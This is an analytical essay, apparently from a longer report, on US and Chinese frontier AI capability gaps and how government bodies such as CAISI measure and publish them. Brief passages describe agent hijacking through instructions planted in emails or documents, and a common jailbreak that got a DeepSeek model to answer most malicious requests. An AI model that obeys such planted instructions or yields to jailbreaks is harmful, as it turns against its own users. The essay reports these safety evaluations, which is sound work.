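# Whether governments should publish assessments of their relative AI capability

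## What a public assessment of relative AI capability is

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) wrote that the capabilities of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek V4 Pro "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body and part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Although the quoted statement is about one company's model, two other findings from the same evaluation make it a comparison between countries. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, and the best American models tended to be roughly 8 months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

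"The frontier" is shorthand for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Frontier developers are the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 8 months are a lag, the time since the leader had the capability the follower has now. CAISI gave V4 Pro and a range of American models the same tests and found that V4 Pro did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about 8 months earlier. This method can't cover unreleased models, which a developer or a state uses internally and outsiders can't test. The figure therefore compares what the two countries' companies have released, which may not be the best that either country has.

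A public assessment is a government body's open statement of where its country stands in AI relative to a named rival. CAISI's sentence qualifies, though it covers only released models. Several other kinds of statement look similar but deserve more or less trust for different reasons.

### What it is easily confused with

An intelligence agency can study the same question using secret sources. Its classified estimate may cover models that no outsider has tested, but the public cannot read or check it. A single report can have both public and classified parts. For example, the report that the House Homeland Security Committee issued with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in November 2026 has a classified annex.

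A safety test measures whether a model helps people who want to do harm, and whether attackers can turn it against its own user. It doesn't require a comparison with a rival model. CAISI tends to publish safety tests and capability comparisons together, which makes them easy to confuse. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model by the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), covers capability in separate chapters from safeguards and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. CAISI was less careful in an earlier press release, when it announced that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones "in performance, cost, security and adoption". When tested with a common jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for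 the American reference models. That is a real gap between the two countries' products, but it isn't evidence of who is ahead in capability, because a company can close it without making its model more capable.

Private indexes and leaderboards do compare capability, and they come out far more often than anything from a government. In the second half of 2026 a reader could have found one for almost any headline:

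- On 17 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena.
- Another ranking, by Artificial Analysis, had Kimi K3 third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).
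- In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent, from scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on a test called LiveBench. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) carried the figure, and added that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.
- By late November the best American model had 65 points on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave those scores and suggested that the lag might grow to nine months.

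Part of this movement is real, since new models kept appearing on both sides, and part comes from how capability was measured. Arena's result was for one kind of coding, and Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before. Converting a percentage gap in test scores into months also requires further assumptions. A government that publishes an assessment has the same measurement problems, but it also creates an official position, which legislators can question and a rival government will interpret as official.

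Politicians often attach claims of winning to official assessments, which give the claims authority. In the press release on DeepSeek, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In the same release, CAISI reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. A later test can confirm or contradict that figure, but probably no test result would oblige anyone to withdraw the word "dominates".

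Companies also publish assessments of their own models. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about 2 months old. CAISI's estimate put it half a year further behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had built. Developers choose which results to publish, so it is unsurprising that their assessments are more favorable than CAISI's. CAISI's figure is not necessarily right either, because CAISI also chose its tests, although it says it fixed the list before seeing the results.

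### Who can publish

CAISI says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and that it is also tasked with assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. The plan's wording on publication, as quoted in a letter from Khanna (2026) to Lutnick, is narrower. It directs CAISI to "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points. On that wording, the instruction to publish concerns propaganda, and publishing a capability comparison is discretionary.

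CAISI's two evaluations of 2025 scored models on how far they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Its evaluations of May and July 2026 compare capabilities and have no such scores. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for propaganda again. He also asked about press reports that others in government had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its model assessments. Khanna is an opposition member and was relying on journalism, so his questions do not show that anyone suppressed a finding. But he also notes that CAISI lost two heads within four months in 2026, one of them four days into the job, and an office with such unstable leadership has little protection if a minister dislikes its results.

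CAISI can test only the models that developers make available to it. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers under its own control and needed no cooperation from Z.ai. American frontier developers mostly keep their weights private, but they work with CAISI. The American models in the capability tests ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, and they included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would lose access to the Chinese models it needs for its comparisons.

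Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. Its published comparison is between open-weight and closed models and names no rival country, so strictly speaking it falls outside the definition. But both open-weight models in it are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, and readers treat it as evidence about the two countries. UK AISI's interest in the gap is more practical than CAISI's. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats the lag as the months defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with capabilities that only a few closed models have today.

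The US intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA, keeps most of its judgements about foreign AI classified. Its regular public report to Congress on foreign threats is the Annual Threat Assessment, and the 2026 edition has passages on AI. Agencies also issue one-off warnings. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models by "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reported. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which transfers some of the other model's capability. Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to it. The warning did not estimate the remaining gap between Chinese and American models.

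### The record so far

The American series began on 30 September 2025, when CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models were behind four American ones across 19 benchmarks. In November, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which had come out on the 6th of that month. In results published on 12 December, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's previous best. CAISI did not give the lag in months in either headline.

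CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 gave a lag of 8 months. CAISI changed the format again for GLM-5.2. Its summary, released on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), compared the model with earlier American models but did not state the lag in months. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, and to Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber tasks. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June, so it lagged by about six months overall and about four in cyber. A single overall figure would have hidden the smaller lag in cyber, the field that worries security officials most.

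Kimi K3 was released on 16 July 2026 and drew the fastest official response on record. Until then, according to Axios, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lag of six to twelve months. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the American frontier and above GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that require working attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, full control over what the target runs, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

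This was a useful but partial correction to the leaderboards of the same week. The two institutes tested only cyber skills, and they had to be selective about those tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. Their aggregate cyber score for the model comes from one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. They did not give a lag in months, and their results could not show whether China had in fact "erased" the lead in general capability.

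UK AISI published its own comparison in the same month. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Its internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but it did not publish that figure until the gap had narrowed. UK AISI also warned that its results don't support conclusions about capabilities other than cyber.

After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, NIST described it as the most capable open-weight model to date for cyber tasks and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the same model trails by 6 to 7 months on a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Two competent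 testers therefore differ by two to three months on one model in one field, which is a large share of the gap they are measuring.

The most recent example came from Congress on 20 November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote that the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. The evidence in the foreword suggests that a shorter lag remains. An American developer had reported in September that Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in the Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. This suggests a lag of about five months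 on one kind of task, which is close to NIST's figure of four and less than six, as the committees said. The committees had run no tests of their own and were arguing for a programme of legislation, so their report lies somewhere between an assessment and a political claim.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, reported on 9 October that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had published the same figure four days earlier. A newspaper's report of a private measurement does not commit the Chinese government to anything, even when the state owns the newspaper.

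### The question

The United States already publishes part of such an assessment, but irregularly and in a form that changes from one model to the next. People have begun to base large decisions on the estimated size of the American lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead, because if they slow more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes this argument and reports that none of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be far enough.

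A government that publishes its judgement of where it stands in AI relative to a rival has to decide whether to cover only released models or also what its agencies believe about unreleased ones. It also has to decide whether everyone may read the assessment or only frontier developers and allied governments, and whether to give only its lead or lag in months or to include the tests, scores and margins of error as well.

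## What it means for a country to be ahead in AI

A country can be ahead in AI in at least five ways. Its companies may have the best released model or the best unreleased one. It may have the most computing power or use AI most widely in its economy, or its armed forces and intelligence services may get the most out of AI. The United States clearly leads in released models and computing power. Which country leads in adoption depends on what one counts, and the public evidence on unreleased models and military use is too thin to rank countries with much confidence.

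Politicians rarely say which kind of lead they mean. In a clip at the start of the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the United States "the AI leader in the world" and says that China is "trailing substantially". Later in the episode, David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, says the lead of American frontier developers could be three, six or 18 months, depending on who you ask. He cares more about which country can spread AI through its economy and into a few national security uses.

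### Released and unreleased models

Evidence of a lead in released models is fairly easy to get by giving both countries' models the same tasks under the same conditions. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so a single reading is a poor guide to the usual gap. Those data end in December 2025, but later estimates are similar. CAISI estimated eight months in May 2026, and The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gave six to nine months in November.

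Evidence about unreleased models would have to come from developers' internal tests, testers with special access, or spies. Outsiders know something about the American models, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and CAISI has tested it, but they know much less about the Chinese ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China operates models that aren't publicly available, and that the actual gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that neither the two governments nor the companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, which is a reason to expect surprises. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which showed that the gap was far narrower than many people had anticipated.

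### Computing power

Computing power is the most lopsided of the five comparisons. Chips are physical goods that cross borders, so customs records give some evidence of where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

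Estimates of the ratio still vary a lot. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a factor of five, The Freedom Frequency uses seven, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses 16. They probably differ partly because they count different things. A country's companies can own chips at home, own them abroad or rent someone else's, and Tom's Hardware reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have been renting capacity to Chinese firms for some time. Smuggling makes the total more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

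The US has a large lead over China in computing power but only a modest lead in models. 80,000 Hours compares a 16-fold lead in computing power with a model lead of six and a half months. According to the AI Futures Project, this is partly because both countries split their chips among many AI companies and other uses, so no single developer has the national total. But the gap between individual companies is also large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. Efficiency may be another reason the lead in models is modest. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes Chinese designs that get more from fewer chips by activating only part of a model for each piece of text or storing its parameters at lower precision.

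People often add electricity and talent to the comparison. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, according to The Freedom Frequency. Qian replies that power can't substitute for the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Qian also gives little weight to stories of star researchers going home, because of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Electricity and talent may help predict a future lead, but a country with plenty of electricity and too few chips isn't ahead in anything models can do today.

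### Adoption in the economy

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that which country is ahead can depend on whether AI use is measured by share of population or by total users. It cites Microsoft's November 2025 estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. On the same estimate, China had more users in total, with 150.4 million to the United States' 57.9 million.

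Neither number shows how deeply people use AI. In a March 2025 McKinsey survey that CSIS also cites, overall use was about the same in Greater China and North America, but 25% of respondents in Greater China used AI regularly for work, against 15% in North America. However, Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of an American essay, reports that American companies use cloud services more than twice as much as Chinese ones. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's model found that they had no systems to collect the data it needed, a problem that a count of hospitals with DeepSeek would not have shown.

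Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, put China ahead in physical industry and point to its lead in installing industrial robots. Robot installations are imperfect evidence of a lead in AI, because industrial robots can run without recent AI models. The United States is far ahead in revenue, since Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue understates the use of Chinese models, because developers give many of them away.

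### Armed forces and intelligence services

Good evidence of a military lead would be working systems in the hands of trained users, with results from exercises or combat. The public record consists more of strategies, contracts and anecdotes. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that put speed first, but The Cipher Brief says the budget did not reflect that priority. It also says China is deploying autonomous drone programmes quickly. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage because the state can require civilian firms to serve the military. None of this measures how well either side's systems perform.

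A country's best model may not reach its own military. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the US government's classified networks. After it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so soldiers can't count on them where an enemy has cut the connection.

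The same article makes the stronger claim that a lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It cites no study for this delay, although slow procurement is a common complaint. More importantly, a delay alone doesn't cancel a lead. If two countries' armed forces both need three years to put a model into service, the country that is eight months ahead will still have military models eight months more advanced.

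A follower can cancel the lead by fielding models faster. Suppose the leader's forces take 36 months to field a model and the follower's take 24 (both figures are invented). The follower's models are 8 months behind, but its forces field them 12 months faster, so they end up 4 months ahead. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, makes roughly this point when he says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data.

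The argument is much weaker for cyber operations. An agency can start looking for software flaws soon after it gets access to a model, without first building the model into a vehicle or weapon. JPMorganChase thinks models like Mythos could widen the gap between countries overnight. So a lead of a few months could matter a good deal in cyber operations and very little for drones.

### How much capability a month represents

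How much capability a lag in months represents depends on how fast the leader was improving.

One common measure of progress is the length of task that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months corresponds to a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). The following is arithmetic, with assumed doubling times:

- If the length doubles every 7 months, an 8-month lag is a factor of about 2.2. When the leader can complete 16-hour tasks, the follower can complete tasks of about 7 hours.
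- If it doubles every 4 months, the same lag is a factor of 4, and the follower can complete tasks of 4 hours.

If one country's AI capability stays four times another's, the lag between them is 14 months when capability doubles every 7 months, but 8 months when it doubles every 4. A government could therefore announce that its rival had caught up by six months even though the ratio between them hadn't changed.

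The size of a lead in index points depends on how fast models are improving. Since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer) came out in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch AI index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An eight-month lead is about 9 points at the first rate and 4 at the second. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two averages needn't agree, because the frontier jumps when new models come out, but a government could honestly cite either four months or seven in a press release.

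An overall figure also hides large differences between tasks. In the tests behind CAISI's 8-month figure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97%. On a set of hard hacking challenges, they scored 71% and 32%. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. That works out to about 12 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance.

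Percentages can be a worse measure of a lead than months. The 3 percent gap in China Daily matches LiveBench scores of 83.4 and 81.1. If those scores are read as shares of tasks solved, the Chinese model failed about 14% more often. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives Stanford's figure of 2.7% for March 2026, which comes from ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. As in chess, only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models.

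### Hard cases

If one country's best model is eight months behind its rival's but its people and companies use AI far more, both governments could truthfully say they are ahead. Which lead matters more depends on how AI changes national power, and the American and Chinese governments seem to hold different views on that. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that frontier capability brings strategic advantage, and the Chinese strategy as a bet on adoption and scale. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, interviewed by The Wire China, agrees that the spread of a technology matters most, but thinks the United States is better at it. The best model matters for finding a new way to attack computer networks, even if only a hundred people can use it, while a somewhat worse model in daily use is probably worth more for productivity.

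"Used more widely" can mean that a country's models are used more or that its economy uses more AI. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb's use of Qwen is both a success for a Chinese developer and an example of AI adoption in the American economy.

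A country whose best system is secret is ahead only for the people who can use that system. It gets no wider economic benefit, and comparisons of released models may mislead everyone else. Suppose the leader holds its models back for 5 months, the follower for 1 month, and the released models are 8 months apart. The real gap is then 12 months. If the follower is the one that waits 5 months and the leader 1, the real gap is 4. (This is arithmetic again, on invented delays.)

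If a follower can copy the leader's models, it is unclear whose capability the lead measures. If the leader published its weights, the follower could have the same model that day, although it would still lack the chips to run it for as many users. Distillation gives the follower less. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the follower close roughly half of that gap. The estimate depends on how reliably computing power can be converted into months. Chan warns that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations. Anthropic says that action against distillation and export-control evasion might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it has a commercial interest in such action because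 it sells the models that its rivals are distilling.

If the estimate is even roughly right, there are two leads to report, one of about six and a half months over the AI China has and one of about 13 months over what China could have built alone. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the lead to slow down, because a follower that learns from the leader's models would also slow down somewhat, and would probably take longer to catch up than its past progress suggests.

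### What a claim to be ahead must specify

A well-defined claim that a country is ahead in AI specifies the kind of lead and the date. If the claim is about models, it specifies which ones it covers, who can use them and which tasks they performed. If it gives the gap in months, it also includes how much capability those months represented at the time. If the follower has been copying the leader, it specifies whether the figure describes what the follower has or what it could build without copying.

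CAISI's May 2026 finding already gives the date, the kind of lead, the models compared and the five fields tested. It would also need to state that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which follows from CAISI's numbers, and that the 8-month gap reflects any gains DeepSeek may have made from distillation.

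## How a lead is calculated from tests of released models

CAISI calculated an 8-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in two steps. It first estimated an ability score for each model from the test tasks it solved and failed, then worked out how long before April 2026 the best American model had V4 Pro's score. The choice of tests affects the result much more than the statistics, which are fairly simple, and most of the argument about the figure is about that choice.

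### Choosing and running the tests

CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it published V4 Pro's scores on nine of them. The set covers cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For example, GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language.

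PortBench and the version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, whose owners keep the tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test on public material, in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original file can look for what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Memorisation makes a public test a worse measure of any model's ability, but it doesn't necessarily favour Chinese models, since Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

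CAISI gave every model the same software for working through long tasks and the same budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. (An output token counts in full, and tokens that the model reads count for much less.)

The size of the token budget can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research. Given 2 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours, and given 10 million, it could complete tasks that take 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget had the same effect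 as about 10 months of progress. Testing models with equal budgets keeps that effect from deciding the comparison outright, but the lag could still differ at a higher budget, because one model might make better use of the extra tokens.

A careless tester could also understate a foreign model's ability by running it badly. CAISI seems to have tried to get the best results it could from the Chinese models. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. When it tested GLM-5.2 two months later, it used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics problems and found that scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

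### Turning answers into an ability score

A plain average of the nine percentages would treat a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. CAISI instead uses an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

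p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model has probability p of solving a task, its odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty cancels out. If the formula is right, the difference in ability therefore describes the gap between the two models on every task.

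CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives each of the five fields equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. Without that rule, the 285 hacking puzzles would far outweigh a mathematics test of 30 problems. It then converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task.

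| Model | GPQA-Diamond | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | ARC-AGI-2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 81% | 78% | 79% | 71% | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 91% | 79% | 60% | 63% | 46% | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 74% | 44% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87% | 73% | 41% | no score | 32% | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds of solving a task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 12.5, which means it solves the task about 7% of the time.

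The same 460-point lead corresponds to a quite different gap in success rates on easier tasks. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time, the formula gives V4 Pro 42%. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, the formula gives V4 Pro 89%, and a reader who saw only the last two percentages might think the models were nearly equal.

The formula's main weakness is that it assigns each model the same ability in every field. V4 Pro solved 74% of FrontierScience, a set of science problems. If all those problems were equally hard, GPT-5.5, with 12.5 times the odds of solving each one, should have solved about 97%, but it solved 79%. A mixture of very easy and very hard problems would explain some of the shortfall, though probably not all of it. So the factor of 12.5 is best read as a compromise between fields where the gap is wide and fields where there is hardly any.

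### Reading months off the chart

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones. In its July report, it defines a frontier model as one with higher ability than any earlier model from the same country, and it starts the lines at OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that reasoned before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the number of months the Chinese line takes to reach the same ability as the American line. CAISI got roughly 8 months, which agrees with its simpler observation that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.

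The margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points, changes the estimated lead by roughly half a month either way. This assumes that GPT-5 was at about V4 Pro's 800 points and that GPT-5.5 reached 1260 eight months later, which means the American frontier was rising by about 57 points a month. The trend lines have their own uncertainty, but the random error in the scores is small compared with the differences between sets of tests.

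Sources disagree about whether the chart shows the gap growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says it does, and contrasts the chart with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap has been fairly steady. tomwong001, in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, describes what appears to be the same chart and finds two lines of similar slope, with China 6 to 9 months behind. In its text, CAISI gives a single lag and doesn't say whether it is growing or shrinking. Each line has so few frontier models that one strong release could change the slope noticeably, so it seems unwise to infer a trend in the gap from the chart.

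In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) uses two methods to convert scores into months. One uses trend lines. The other finds the two American models that scored just below and just above a Chinese model, and uses their release dates to set lower and upper limits on the lag. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the second method gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, compared with 6.1 months from the trend lines. The Kimi K3 score was preliminary, and scaling01 calculated it with Epoch AI's method.

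All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower can take much longer than that to reach the leader's present level. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Mythos Preview did not affect the estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 was far below its level. A large American advance can therefore leave the usual measure of the lead unchanged for a while. The time the follower will need to catch up is more relevant to how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead, but it is a forecast, and scaling01's range using only Z.ai's trend is 6.6 to 12.5 months.

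A backward-looking lag also depends on the date of measurement. It is smallest on the day the follower releases a new best model, then grows by a month every month until the next one. If GLM-5.2 was six months behind when it came out in June and no better Chinese model had followed by August, the lag would then have been eight months, even if neither country's rate of progress had changed.

### Why DeepSeek's tests gave 2 months and CAISI's gave 8

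CAISI's scores partly support DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, which was two months old. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. Anyone who published only those five results could honestly conclude that V4 Pro had caught up with Opus 4.6.

V4 Pro did worse on the other four tests, trailing Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 14 on the hacking puzzles, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's report didn't include the last three. Adding them accounts for most of the difference between a lead of 2 months and one of 8.

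DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro for the public tests, which would partly explain why it did worse on the private ones, but it also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The difficulty of the tests probably matters at least as much. When every strong model solves over 90% of a test, their scores can differ only slightly. In item response theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 for a task solved half the time and about 0.04 for one solved 96% of the time, so the second task gives less than a sixth as much information.

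CAISI had found the same pattern in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model scored 84% on GPQA, compared with 87% for GPT-5, and did slightly better than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

This is also why a gap of about 3% on a public leaderboard is compatible with estimates of a lead of either 2 months or 8. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on GPQA-Diamond and V4 Pro scored 90%, a gap of 6 points. On PortBench they scored 78% and 44%, a gap of 34 points. An average dominated by tests like GPQA-Diamond will show a gap of a few per cent, even if the trailing model fails most of the hardest work. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 9% in May and 3% in the autumn. Chinese models clearly improved on the test behind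 those figures, but that does not mean four-fifths of the American lead had gone.

Stanford's AI Index has a similar problem for a different reason. Caixin Global (2026) reported the Index's 2.7% gap as "near parity". If the Arena ratings behind that figure work like chess ratings, voters would prefer the top American model's answer to the top Chinese model's about 56% of the time. These votes do measure how much people like the answers to the questions they happen to ask. CAISI's 460 points are on a very similar scale, but they measure success at tasks that ordinary users rarely set.

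### Why the published estimates differ

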